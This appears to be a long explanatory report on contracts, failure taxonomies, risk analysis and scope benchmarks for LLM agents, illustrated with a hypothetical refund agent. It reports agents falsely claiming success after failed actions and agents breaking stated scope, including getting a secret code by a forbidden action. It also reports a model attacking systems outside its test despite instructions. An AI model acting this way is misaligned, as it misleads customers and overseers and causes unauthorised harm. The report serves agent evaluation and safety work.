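I and O specify the inputs and outputs, and S lists the agent's tools and skills. R is a set of resource budgets (not Bhardwaj's recovery mechanism), and T limits the duration. Φ contains the criteria for success and Ψ the conditions that end the run whether or not it has succeeded. The authors' example budget allows 100,000 tokens, the word fragments in which providers measure and bill a model's input and output. It also allows 50 calls to outside services, 10 rounds of work, 10 web searches, 300 seconds of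 computing time and $5. If c_i(t) is the amount of resource i used by time t and b_i is its budget, the contract requires

c_i(t) ≤ b_i for every i

Exhausting any one budget ends the run, even if plenty of the others remains.

Success criteria, by contrast, are weighted, and the agent fulfils the contract when the weights of the criteria it meets add up to at least a set threshold. This suits goals where meeting one can make up for missing another, but it would be dangerous for the refund itself. If "correct amount" had a weight of 0.3, two less important criteria had 0.35 each and the threshold was 0.7, the agent could refund the wrong amount and still fulfil its contract.

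When an agent delegates work, its helpers spend from its budget. Ye and Tan call the rule for this a conservation law. For every resource r, the consumption of all agents j together has to stay within the total:

Σ_j c_j⁽ʳ⁾ ≤ B⁽ʳ⁾

Suppose a coordinating agent has 100,000 tokens. It keeps 10,000 in reserve, in line with the 10–15% that Ye and Tan consider typical, and gives three helpers 30,000 each. If one helper finishes after using 18,000, its unused 12,000 go back to the reserve, which the coordinator can use to help a slower one. A helper that starts helpers of its own must give them tokens from its 30,000, so adding agents never increases the total budget.

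The law is easier to enforce for allotments than for actual spending, because software learns how many tokens a call used only after the call returns. The software can refuse the next call but can't stop the current one. In the workshop version of *Agent Contracts*, Ye and Tan use "soft enforcement" for telling the model how much budget it has left and "hard enforcement" for halting it from outside. These terms describe how the software applies a limit, while Bhardwaj's hard and soft rules differ in how serious a violation is.

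### Four experiments with budgets

Ye and Tan tested their contracts on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite, two small Google models from 2025.

| Task | With a contract | Baseline | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70 programming problems; one agent codes, another reviews | 50,000 tokens, 3 rounds, running display of the budget | No token limit, 6 rounds, no display | 3,461 tokens on average against 34,606; 52.9% solved against 60.0% |
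| 50 research topics; three agents in sequence | Up to 100,000 tokens divided among the agents, limits on tools | No limits | No over-allotment; standard deviation of quality 1.75 against 9.07 |
| 24 crisis messages; one agent | Quality threshold and a limit on rounds | No contract | 23% fewer tokens; no significant difference in quality |
| 50 logic puzzles | Three modes with more or less reasoning and time | None; the modes are compared with each other | 70%, 76% and 86% solved |

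The main result, a 90% saving on the programming problems, can't have come from the token budget stopping long runs. No contracted run reached 50,000 tokens, because even one would have pushed the variance in token use above 30 million, and it was only 10.1 million. The saving must have come from the stricter limits on rounds and calls, the budget display, or both, and the experiment doesn't separate them. The contracts may also have led agents to solve fewer problems. Contracted agents solved 37 of the 70 problems and the others solved 42. That difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.13), but the sample is too small to rule out a real effect.

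In the research experiment, the software never allotted more than the total, as expected, because it checks the sum before handing out budgets. However, one agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the software halted it. That 16,000-token excess is larger than a typical reserve on a total of 100,000, so the system could have broken the conservation law if the other agents had spent their full allotments. The steadier quality with contracts is largely due to one disastrous run without a contract. When Ye and Tan exclude that run, the variance with contracts is only 1.4 times lower, instead of 26.7 times.

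Something similar happened in the experiment on crisis messages, where one agent without a contract kept evaluating its own draft and never submitted it, while the agent with a contract submitted its draft. A limit on rounds prevents this kind of failure, but this is one case from an experiment with only 24 scenarios.

Ye and Tan interpret the logic puzzle results as a trade-off between resources and quality, but timeouts explain most of the difference between the modes. The fastest mode ran out of time on 26% of the puzzles and the most thorough on 10%. If the reported results count timeouts as failures, the fastest, middle and most thorough modes solved about 95%, 88% and 96% of the puzzles they finished. The two versions of the paper also give different time limits but report identical results. The limits are 8, 10 and 30 seconds in the full version and 30, 60 and 90 seconds in the workshop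 version. The middle mode took 12.5 seconds on average, which doesn't fit an enforced limit of 10 seconds.

The experiments reasonably support limiting rounds, which takes almost no effort to implement. They provide less evidence about how tight a budget can be before an agent's work gets worse.

### The refund agent's contract

The contract below combines the three designs, using invented figures. It takes its numbered rules and ways of stopping from Song, its hard and soft rules from Bhardwaj, and its budget from Ye and Tan. It covers one decision, whether to refund a claim for damaged or faulty goods, and the head of customer service owns it.

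| Rule | Clause | Who can check it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R01, precondition | The claim includes an order number, and the signed-in customer placed that order. | Program |
| R02, evidence | Before deciding, the agent has read the order, the delivery date and the refund history within the last five minutes. | Program |
| R03, outcome | The run ends with a refund of the price paid for the faulty item, with the claim in a person's queue, or with the claim open and the customer told what is missing. | Program for how the run ended; judgment for whether the item was faulty |
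| R04, hard | Refunds on one order never total more than $100. | Program |
| R05, hard | Money goes only to the card that paid for the order. The agent never edits orders or closes cases. | Program |
| R06, abstain | If a lookup under R02 fails or its result is out of date, the agent neither pays nor refuses, and it tells the customer what it couldn't check. | Program for the payment; judgment for the message |
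| R07, clarify | If the message could refer to several items in the order, the agent asks which one. | Judgment |
| R08, escalate | A person decides if the refund would break R04, if delivery was more than 30 days ago, if an outside seller supplied the item, if the fault is unclear, or if the message might involve an injury. | Program for amount, date and seller; judgment for the rest |
| R09, soft | Messages are polite and leave no uncorrected promise about when the money will arrive. The agent repairs any lapse within two steps. | Judgment |
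| R10, budget | The run uses at most 12 tool calls, 30,000 tokens, $0.50 and three minutes. After that, a person gets the claim. | Program |

The acceptance criteria could follow Song's template. A new version of the agent would have to run five times on every test case, obeying the hard rules and stopping where R06 and R08 require it each time. For the ordinary outcomes, it would have to succeed in all five trials on at least 95% of the cases.

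A program can fully check five of the ten rules (R01, R02, R04, R05 and R10), which concern money, records and procedure. An agent could obey all five and still refund an undamaged lamp, because a program can confirm that the agent read the order but not that it understood the photo. These five rules limit how much a bad decision can cost, but whether the decision is right depends mostly on R03 and R08.

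Song wants ordinary code to check every safety rule, since a language model used as a grader can share the blind spots of the model it grades. R08 can't fully meet this standard, because ordinary code can't reliably recognise an injury in a customer's message. The shop could have employees read a sample of the messages the agent didn't escalate, but this is slower and finds mistakes only after they happen.

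R10 depends on the software around the agent, which has to pass the claim on once the agent has used up its budget and can't make another call. Otherwise, the limit would stop an endless run but the claim would be lost.

### Cases that nobody foresaw

One objection is that a contract covers only what its authors thought of. Suppose a popular video explains how to get a free lamp from the shop, and 300 customers claim in one evening that theirs arrived broken, attaching convincing photos. Each $64 refund goes to the right card after a successful lookup, so the agent obeys its contract every time, but the shop loses $19,200.

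Song concedes that an agent can pass every test and still fail in a way the contract omits, and proposes to keep revising the contract. Software compares every real run, including the apparently successful ones, with the known scenarios and rules. Runs that resemble no scenario go to experts, who look for groups of similar cases and decide whether the contract needs a new rule. This would work well if customers began asking for repairs instead of refunds. It would probably miss the 300 claims, because each looks just like the shop's most ordinary scenario. Song reports no measurements of how many unforeseen cases the method catches, and the method can catch a new kind of case only after the first ones have happened.

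Some surprises can be found earlier. Song recommends checking real records before anyone approves the contract, to find missing fields, conflicting sources and empty entries that mean different things. The shop might discover that the record of a gift order lists only the giver, so R01 would exclude the recipient, who has the broken lamp. This check can reveal surprises in the data but not in how people will behave later.

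The contract itself also gives some protection against unforeseen cases. R01 stops the gift claim even if nobody had gifts in mind, and R06 applies whatever the reason for a failed lookup. If such a case leaves evidence missing or calls for a forbidden action, it ends in a delay instead of a wrong payment. But the agent will sometimes turn away or delay customers whom a sensible employee would have helped at once.

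Limits on totals help with cases that look ordinary. R04 caps the refund on each order, but no rule caps the total for an evening. The shop could treat refunds as a shared resource and apply Ye and Tan's conservation law to all runs together. With a limit of $2,000 a day, the agent would refund 31 lamps, or $1,984, and pass the remaining claims to a person. Some honest customers would have to wait until morning. To set the limit, the shop would only need to decide how much it can afford to lose in a day, without having to foresee the video.

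Unforeseen cases arise with or without a contract. Song observes that when a coding assistant builds an agent from a loose description, it fills every gap with a default that nobody reviews until it fails. With a contract, the shop can check the 300 traces against the ten rules and see that the agent broke none of them. The shop therefore needs to add a rule, R11, that limits the day's refunds, rather than rewrite the prompt.

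## In what ways do single-purpose agents fail?

The shop's rules describe how its refund agent should behave, but not which rules the agent is likely to break or where in a run to look for the cause. The agent handles every claim in roughly the same order. It reads the request, gathers information, picks a tool, fills in the arguments and reads the result, then either continues or stops and reports. Something different can go wrong at each step.

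### From the request to the final message

An agent can misread the goal and still carry out every later step correctly, so the trace looks like a success. For example, a customer writes, "My lamp arrived broken and I need one by Friday." She wants a new lamp, but the agent refunds her $64. Vinay (2025) observes in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* that engineers often blame such failures on faulty reasoning when the real problem is an ambiguous request.

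Another customer mentions in her first message that the shop has already given her $20 for the broken lamp. Eight steps later, the agent refunds the full $64. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao et al., 2026) calls this a context miss because the agent overlooked information it had. If the shop had paid the $20 at its counter and nobody had recorded it or told the agent, the failure would be insufficient context instead. A different prompt or model might fix a context miss, but fixing insufficient context requires better records.

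The agent may choose a real but unsuitable tool, for example by passing a clear $64 claim to a person. It may also call a tool that doesn't exist, such as "issue store credit". *CRITICTOOL* (2025), a benchmark of how models deal with tool errors, treats these as separate errors. The surrounding software rejects the invented tool at once, while the unnecessary handover produces no error message and adds to that person's queue.

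A call to the right tool can still contain a wrong argument. The agent might swap two digits and refund order 4471 instead of 4417. If the customer gave no order number, the agent might make one up. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a synthesis of 27 papers, describes an earlier experiment in which models tended to invent plausible values for missing information instead of asking for it. R01 rules out the refund if the invented number matches another customer's order, but not if it matches a different order by the same customer.

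The agent can also misread a correct result. For example, if the order record lists two lamps for $64 in total and only one broke, the agent might refund $64 instead of $32.

After each result, the agent has to decide whether to go on. If the order database is slow, the agent may get stuck in a loop, requesting the same record until the budget in R10 runs out. It may also stop too early, for example by refunding a broken lamp and ending the run when the customer also reported a broken vase.

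Finally, the agent may falsely report success. For example, the payment tool returns an error, but the agent tells the customer that the money is on its way. This failure can stay hidden for days, because the customer has no reason to complain until the money fails to arrive. *HINTBench* (2026), a set of traces with deliberately inserted faults, contains a similar case in which a call to send an email fails because the mail server times out, but the agent tells the user that all participants have received the message.

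One failure often leads to another. For example, an agent might invent an order number, repeat the failed lookup several times and then report a refund that never happened. Anyone who counts failures has to decide which of these mistakes to record. Agents can also leave their permitted scope or fail to ask for help, but testing for this requires tasks at the limits of what they should handle alone.

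### Three ways to classify failures

Kokane, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ToolScan*, sorted errors in tool calls into seven types: too few calls, exact repeats, wrong values, invented parameter names, values of the wrong type, invented functions and invalid formatting. They generated about 600 queries, largely with GPT-4, and kept 150, and people annotated the acceptable sequences of calls for each. *ToolScan* classified errors by comparing each model's calls with these sequences, so nobody had to interpret a trace.

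The most common error was making too few calls. When a user asked for details of the film *Endgame* and where to stream it, GPT-4 looked up only the film's details. GPT-4 still did best of the thirteen models, completing 73% of the queries. The scores are now dated, but later researchers still build on the seven error types. These types cover only errors visible in a call, which may include a misread goal if it leads to a wrong value, but not a false report to the customer.

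Bi and colleagues look at the whole trace. They distinguish ten failure modes in three groups:

| Group | Failure modes |
| --- | --- |
| Reasoning | Using wrong or invented context; not following instructions; lacking information; overlooking information |
| Control flow | Continuing after the task is done; stopping too early; repeating steps |
| Action | Acting against one's own reasoning; calling a tool incorrectly; an error while the tool runs |

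They derived the scheme from failed traces and earlier classifications. To test automatic diagnosis, they took runs in which agents had succeeded, injected a failure that made the task fail, and checked every altered trace by hand. This left 303 traces. Each trace's label is based on the injected failure, so it doesn't depend on two people agreeing about what went wrong. But injected failures may differ from natural ones. The researchers also spread the failures roughly evenly over the ten modes, so the dataset can't show which modes are common.

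Failures were still hard to diagnose. When Bi and colleagues gave GPT-4o or GPT-5.1 a whole trace and the list of failure modes, the model identified the right mode in 18–21% of cases and the exact step in 2–4%. With the same models, their own tool, which converts the trace into a structured graph and then checks for each mode separately, identified the right mode in 42–46% of cases and the exact step in 28–31%.

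Some of the modes overlap. An agent that reports a refund it never made fits three of them, because it has asserted a tool result that doesn't exist (wrong context), reached a conclusion without evidence (overlooked information) and claimed progress it hasn't made (action against its reasoning). The mode for lacking information applies when an agent correctly states that necessary information is missing, which is what R06 requires of the refund agent when a lookup fails. A shop that used this scheme unchanged would therefore count correct abstentions as failures.

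*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) also records who or what is responsible for a failure. If a refund call fails because the agent supplied a wrong order number, the failure is labelled "agentic"; if the call was valid but the payment service was down, it is "non-agentic". If the service sent a garbled reply and the agent didn't check it, the label may be "mixed". All three cases look the same to the customer, but a better prompt won't help when the payment service is down. The labels roughly correspond to the earlier distinction between a broken guarantee and a failed assumption.

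Their scheme has 65 types of failure, and it also records the stage of the run and the capability involved. They built it from 397 failures in research papers and extended it with 1,196 from the code-hosting site GitHub, which came from 467 bug reports and code changes in 229 projects. One person was the main labeller, with a language model as a second reviewer. In a pilot, agreement was poor, with a kappa of about 0.3 to 0.4. (Kappa is 0 when two labellers agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree.) The researchers then rewrote their definitions. Later a second person, who couldn't see the existing labels, classified 150 of the GitHub failures and 80 of those from papers:

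| Label | Kappa, GitHub | Kappa, papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Responsibility | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Stage of the run | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Capability | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Type of failure | 0.65 | 0.72 |

This is decent agreement for 65 types, but two people would still label many individual failures differently.

The mix of failures differs greatly between the two collections. Faults in outside tools and services make up 26.3% of the GitHub failures but 2.8% of those from papers. Planning failures make up 0.7% of the GitHub failures and 8.1% of those from papers. Li and colleagues warn against treating either set of percentages as real-world frequencies. Developers can easily see and report a broken connection, but they may never report a bad plan.

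Responsibility labels could help engineers decide where to start looking for a fix, though the evidence is thin. Li and colleagues inspected 50 failures of the most common kind on GitHub, in which something goes wrong while the agent carries out an action. Only 17 had a visible fix. Of these, developers fixed all ten non-agentic failures outside the agent and four of the seven agentic ones inside it.

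The schemes also differ in which mistake they record when one leads to another. Li and colleagues label the earliest stage with evidence of the defect, so they would record the invented order number. Bi and colleagues select the mistake that best explains the bad outcome, which could be a later one. A shop that compares failures from month to month therefore has to use one rule throughout.

Albayaydh and colleagues take the overlap between separately developed schemes as evidence that the categories are sound, but some of that overlap exists because Bi and colleagues drew on earlier classifications. A better test is whether a finished scheme fits new cases. Li and colleagues finalized their scheme, then applied it to 69 failures from papers published later, and 68 fitted an existing type. The scheme includes general types for failures with too little detail to classify further, which makes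 a good fit easier.

### Twelve kinds of tool error

*When Agents Fail to Act* (Huang, Malwe and Wang, 2026) extends ToolScan's approach to a system of three agents that check invoices against a database. The agents hand work to one another, but the error categories cover only their tool calls. There are twelve categories, one for each combination of three tools (reading text from images, querying the database and updating it) and four errors (no valid call, wrong arguments, an error while the tool runs, and a result that causes a later step to fail).

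Each model ran on 1,980 synthetic tasks, half with images and half with text only, at a temperature of zero. The Qwen2.5 models come in several sizes, measured in billions of parameters (B), and ran compressed on local hardware.

| Model | Success rate | Failed tasks | Most frequent error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 13.9% | 1,704 | No valid call to update the database (1,637) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57.3% | 845 | No valid database query (415) |
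| Qwen2.5 14B | 96.6% | 67 | No valid database query (46) |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 100% | 0 | None |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 95.1% | 97 | No valid database query (85) |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 0 | None |

The paper's headline error rate of 89% for the 3B model covers only one type of error on the image tasks, the failure to make a valid call to update the database (881 of 990 cases). On the text tasks, the model made the same error in 76% of cases. Errors fell steeply as model size increased up to 32B, but the largest model did worse than the 14B and 32B models. Huang and colleagues suggest that the task itself imposes a limit, but they don't test this.

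The researchers read 200 failed runs to see why small models made no valid tool call. In about 68% of them, the model answered in ordinary prose without trying to call the tool. For example, the 7B model sometimes stated a payment amount when it should have queried the database. A refund agent with this problem would write "I have refunded your $64" without calling the payment tool. In the other 32% of runs, the model tried to call a tool but got the name or format wrong.

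A perfect score on 1,980 tasks would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.15% if the tasks were independent, but synthetic invoices resemble one another more than real ones do. Huang and colleagues also leave for future work the cases in which an agent should not act. These cases matter a great deal for a refund agent, because a model that always calls the payment tool correctly may call it for an undamaged lamp.

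### What newer models change

Huang and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025, and the best ones already rarely got a tool call wrong in a well-defined job. In their synthesis, Albayaydh and colleagues also find substantial progress in choosing a tool for a single request, but they report that performance still drops when an agent has to keep track of a long exchange or decide whether to call a tool at all.

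False reports of success have persisted in more recent models. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) analysed 9,876 simulated customer-service runs by eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The agents succeeded in 82% of the runs. In 616 (36%) of the 1,730 failures, the agent ended by confidently stating that it had done what the customer wanted. This share ranged from 13% to 79% across models. It was highest for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a reasoning model that tended to rationalise in its written reasoning that the task was complete instead of checking.

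Advani identified false success with a program that searched the last message of each failed run for phrases such as "has been processed". A manual check of 200 failures matched the program's results in 91.5% of cases. The program may still count some runs as false successes when the agent took the action it reported but got something else wrong, such as a second item.

*CodeActionBench* (2026) tests newer models on a very different job, controlling a robot. The agents had to state at the end of each attempt whether they had succeeded. One agent, Astra, wrongly claimed success on 15% of its failed attempts, and two agents that used Opus did so on 34% and 27%. These figures aren't comparable with Advani's, because the robot agents judged their work partly from camera images, and each agent had only a few dozen successful attempts. But they suggest that a stronger model doesn't by itself remove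 the problem.

With a better model, the shop's agent will probably invent fewer tools and make fewer badly formatted calls, which software would have caught anyway. Misread goals and false reports, which look like normal runs, will then make up a larger share of the remaining failures.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

The shop can't work on every failure at once. Engineers in aerospace, car manufacturing and medical devices set priorities with failure mode and effects analysis, or FMEA. *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025) describes the usual procedure. Engineers list what the system has to do, then the ways in which each part could fail to do it, and then the causes and effects of each failure. They score each failure mode from 1 to 10 for severity (S), for how often it occurs (O) and for how hard it is to detect (D). The product is the risk priority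 number:

RPN = S × O × D

Finally, they propose actions to address the failures. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adapts the procedure to AI and links each failure mode to its causes, observable signals and controls. The causes include organisational ones, such as unclear escalation paths, which affect whether anyone notices a technical failure.

A register for the refund agent could start with these four rows. The scores are invented, and a high D means the shop would probably not notice the failure.

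| Failure mode | S | O | D | RPN | Clause | Test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The payment fails, but the agent tells the customer that the money is on its way | 5 | 4 | 8 | 160 | R03 | Make the payment tool return an error. The claim must end up with a person or stay open, and the customer must hear the truth. |
| The message could mean the lamp or the vase, and the agent picks one without asking | 3 | 6 | 7 | 126 | R07 | Send "It arrived broken" for an order with both items. The agent must ask before it pays. |
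| The agent treats a message about an electric shock as an ordinary refund | 10 | 2 | 6 | 120 | R08 | Describe injuries in many different ways. Every claim must reach a person. |
| The payment confirmation arrives late, and the agent pays again | 4 | 3 | 2 | 24 | R03, R04 | Delay the confirmation for a $40 vase. The records must show one refund of $40. |

The row about late confirmation shows a weakness in the contract. R04 would stop a second refund for the $64 lamp but allow one for a $40 vase, because the total is only $80. Refunding $80 is wrong under R03, but the shop finds out only when it checks the finished run. The shop could add a rule that the agent must reread the refund history after an unclear payment result before paying again.

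*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) requires a check to cover every expected effect of a tool call, because a check that only confirms a record exists will pass a partly completed action. For the refund agent, the check has to compare the order, the amount and the card. The paper also warns that a check can wrongly report a failure when a change takes time to appear. An agent that rereads the refund history too soon could still pay twice.

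The detectability score depends on the shop's checks as well as on the agent. If the shop relied on another language model to read the traces, it would miss many false reports. Advani tried five such judges with several sets of instructions on the customer-service runs. The best scored 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation of false from genuine success, largely because the judges treated confident closing messages as evidence that the agent had finished the job. A program that compares the closing messages with the payment records every night would do much better. The agent would mislead as many customers, but the shop would find out by the next morning, which might lower D for false reports from 8 to 2 and the RPN from 160 to 40.

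### Why the product can mislead

In the register, picking the wrong item has a higher RPN than ignoring an electric shock, because multiplication lets a high frequency make up for a low severity. Few shop owners would accept that ranking, since a wrong item costs a few dollars and calls for an apology, while a dangerous lamp could injure more people.

The scores are also ranks rather than amounts. *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), a risk analysis of checks in radiotherapy, uses a scale on which moving from rank 1 to rank 2 doubles the frequency of a failure, from 0.01% of cases to 0.02%. For detectability, the same step multiplies the chance that nobody notices the failure by twenty, from 0.01% to 0.2%.

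On this scale, two equally severe failures can have the same RPN even though one occurs unnoticed ten times as often as the other. A failure with O = 2 and D = 1 occurs unnoticed in 0.02% × 0.01% of cases, or 2 in 100 million. A failure with O = 1 and D = 2 does so in 0.01% × 0.2% of cases, or 2 in 10 million.

Small disagreements over scores can also change the order. If a colleague scored the frequency of wrong items as 5 instead of 6, the RPN for wrong items would fall from 126 to 105 and the electric shock would move ahead. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) reviews attempts to use AI to make scoring less subjective, and lists inconsistent scores as a weakness of using language models to do it.

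*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) multiplies severity, probability and exposure to score agent failures, but it also sends failures in the two highest severity levels to a person. The shop could similarly deal with any failure of severity 9 or 10 first and use the RPN only to sort the rest. Low scores on the other factors then couldn't offset a high severity score, though somebody would still have to judge severity.

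The list of failure modes would be incomplete even with a better formula. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) notes that FMEA starts from individual components and functions rather than from the overall event to be prevented. On the evening when 300 customers claim a free lamp, every component works as intended, so an engineer who checks components one by one could easily miss that risk.

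### Failure rates from another deployment

Advani's results show that frequency scores taken from published studies could be far off. With the same eight models, false success accounted for 45% of failures at the simulated airline and 47% in the simulated shop, but only 3% at the telecom company. As a share of all runs, this is about one in ten for the airline and the shop, and one in 270 for the telecom company.

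Advani suggests the telecom figure is low because the simulated customer there can also check whether an action worked. The tasks also differ, so the comparison doesn't establish the cause. If Advani is right, the refund agent's rate would depend partly on whether customers can see their refund status online, which is independent of the model.

The hardware an agent runs on can also affect how often it fails. In the invoice study, the 7B model's success rate ranged from 49.3% to 58.5% across three types of computer, with the same tasks and a temperature of zero. The 14B model's rate ranged only from 96.6% to 97.4%.

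The list of failure modes transfers much better than the rates, so the shop can borrow the list and measure its own rates. *AGENTOPS01-BP03 Develop test scenarios that accurately capture failures of dependent components*, from the cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS), recommends a catalogue of failure modes for every agent, with a named owner for each category. It also recommends turning each failure in real use into a test that runs again whenever the agent's behaviour changes. AWS sells tools for this, but a small shop could begin with the four tests in the register and a spreadsheet. If the payment tool fails on 200 test claims and the agent reports success on 14 of them, the agent's rate of false success reports when the tool fails is 7%. To work out how often this happens in real use, the shop also has to count how often the payment tool fails.

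## Do agents stay inside their boundary when a task pushes them out of it?

Most claims fall within the refund agent's limits. When a $64 lamp arrives broken, for example, the agent pays because the refund is under its $100 cap. But when a customer wants $240 back today, the agent's job of settling claims conflicts with its rules.

Staying inside the boundary takes three separate abilities. The agent first has to recognise that the claim exceeds its limit. It then has to stop, even if it sees a way around the limit, such as splitting a $240 refund into three of $80 when the cap applies only to single payments. It also has to ask when a claim is ambiguous, as when "it arrived broken" could mean the lamp or the vase. An agent may recognise that $240 is too much and split the payment anyway, or respect every limit and still guess which item broke.

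### Goals that only a violation can reach

*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents stop when they can reach their goal only by breaking a rule. In its 30 tasks, agents test websites for security weaknesses with the owner's permission. In one task, the agent has an ordinary employee's login to a helpdesk and must find out whether that login gives access to a secret code in a restricted ticket. The agent may try to open the ticket, but the attempt fails. It can get the code only by assigning the ticket to itself, and its instructions forbid changing who owns a ticket, so it should end the run after the failed attempt.

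Each task comes in three versions. The first has no restrictions, to show what the agent can do. The second states the scope in a casual message, and the third states it in a formal brief that lists what is in and out of scope. Eight models attempted each version three times, for 2,160 runs in total.

The code lies behind the boundary and the agent can't guess it, so an agent that submits it under a scope statement must have broken the scope. Let M be 1 if the agent submits the code and Y be 1 if it breaks the scope. The design guarantees

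M ≤ Y

If the agent returns with the code (M = 1), it must have crossed the boundary (Y = 1), provided the task's designers haven't overlooked a permitted route to the code. They check for such routes by hand but can't prove that none exist. If the agent returns without the code (M = 0), Y can be 0 or 1, because the agent may have stopped at the boundary, been too weak to find the forbidden route, or taken that route and failed to get the code.

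For the runs without a submitted code, Caldwell and colleagues had another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, check the traces for forbidden actions. An expert then labelled 100 of these runs without seeing the model's verdicts. The expert found no violations that the model had missed, but confirmed only 36 of the 50 that the model had flagged.

| Model | Solved, no scope stated | Proven violations, scope stated | All estimated violations, casual wording | All estimated violations, formal wording |
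| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81% | 9% | 36% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71% | 32% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 68% | 23% | 53% | 61% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54% | 19% | 46% | 44% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54% | 13% | 37% | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 44% | 20% | 39% | 40% |
| Trinity Large Thinking | 12% | 4% | 10% | 17% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 12% | 4% | 24% | 25% |

The last two columns are calculated from each model's overall rate and the published difference between the wordings. Across all models, agents broke the stated scope in an estimated 39% of runs. Correcting for the judge's false alarms lowers the overall estimate for Sonnet 4.6 from 66% to 62%, for Opus 4.8 from 30% to 23%, and for Trinity from 13% to 4%.

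Stating the scope clearly reduced the share of runs in which Opus 4.8 obtained and submitted the code from 81% without restrictions to 9%. More capable models aren't reliably better or worse at staying within scope. Opus 4.8 solved more tasks than Sonnet 4.6 and broke the scope about half as often. Trinity had the lowest violation rate, but it solved only 12% of the tasks even when everything was allowed, so it may often have failed to find the forbidden route.

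In 46 runs, the agent obtained the code by a forbidden action and then didn't submit it. Caldwell and colleagues describe a recurring pattern in which an agent crosses the boundary, realises it, and spends its remaining turns looking for a permitted route. A check of only the final answer would count such a run as harmless. A refund agent that behaved this way would send the money before realising that it shouldn't have.

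The formal wording didn't help overall. The two wordings differed by an average of 0.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.0 points in one direction to 4.2 in the other. Opus 4.8 did better with the formal wording, but 30 tasks are too few to establish an effect for a single model. The shop therefore shouldn't expect much from rewriting its prompt in the style of a contract, and has more reason to rely on software outside the model to block forbidden payments.

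### Gaps that only a person can fill

Whether an agent asks for help requires a different kind of test, because the agent isn't up against a prohibition. For *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) had trained annotators put three to five gaps into each of 150 programming tasks and 150 database tasks. Of the gaps, 42% are missing facts, 36% are ambiguous requests and 22% are contradictions. In one database task, for example, the agent has to count "quick pit stops" without being given a definition of "quick". The annotators chose gaps that an agent can't fill by guessing or searching, and an agent has to resolve all of them to complete the task.

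The agent can ask a simulated colleague questions. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, compares each question with the list of gaps and returns either the stored answer or "irrelevant question". In a validation test, it wrongly rejected about 9% of good questions. It also fills only one gap per question, so an agent that asks about two things at once gets less help than a real colleague would give.

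Trinh and colleagues score the questions by recall, the share of gaps that the agent resolves, and precision, the share of its questions that are relevant. They combine these into

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four of five gaps has 80% recall but only 8% precision, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

In the table, the first figure in each cell is for database tasks and the second for programming. Success means at least one of three attempts worked (pass@3).

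| Model | Success with all information | Success when it had to ask | Recall | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% / 67% | 5% / 2% | 14% / 24% | 55% / 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% / 67% | 17% / 1% | 23% / 27% | 54% / 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% / 85% | 35% / 5% | 59% / 36% | 36% / 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% / 69% | 39% / 9% | 61% / 35% | 54% / 26% |

GPT-5.5 did best on a longer list of ten models, but solved only 29% of all tasks when it had to ask. It improved most in programming, where it reached 32%.

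Agents notice many gaps only once they start the work. When Opus 4.6 had to ask its questions using only the database task's description, without looking at the database, its recall fell from 61% to 11%. The refund agent similarly learns that the word "it" is ambiguous only when it reads the order and finds two items.

To find out why agents didn't ask, Trinh and colleagues had a language model classify more than 3,600 failed runs. They report that its labels were largely consistent when the classification was repeated and that they spot-checked them, but they don't report how often the labels matched human judgments. In their failed runs, the GPT models mostly acted on wrong beliefs. For example, GPT-5.4 was asked to find mentorship badges but dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for any badge. Giving these models the ability to ask changed little, because they rarely noticed that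 anything was missing.

Claude Opus 4.6 more often noticed a problem but didn't act on it. On database tasks, Trinh and colleagues found that in nine of only 20 "alignment" failures (runs in which an agent pursues the wrong goal or makes something up), it recognised that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. The model had nobody to ask in any of these runs. When it could ask, the number was still eight of 20, which is better evidence that recognising a gap doesn't reliably lead a model to ask about it.

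Gemini 3.1 Pro did better on database tasks when it could ask questions. Its tool-use failures fell from 50 to 17, with stalled runs dropping from 28 to three and runs with wrong calls from 19 to 14. Trinh and colleagues emphasise the shift from stalling to wrong calls, which rose from 38% to 82% of failures because stalled runs fell more sharply.

### Newer models

Neither benchmark includes the most capable models of autumn 2026, but the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested some of them in simulated security work. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on software outside the scope of its test in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity. When AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that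 only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally attacked other systems.

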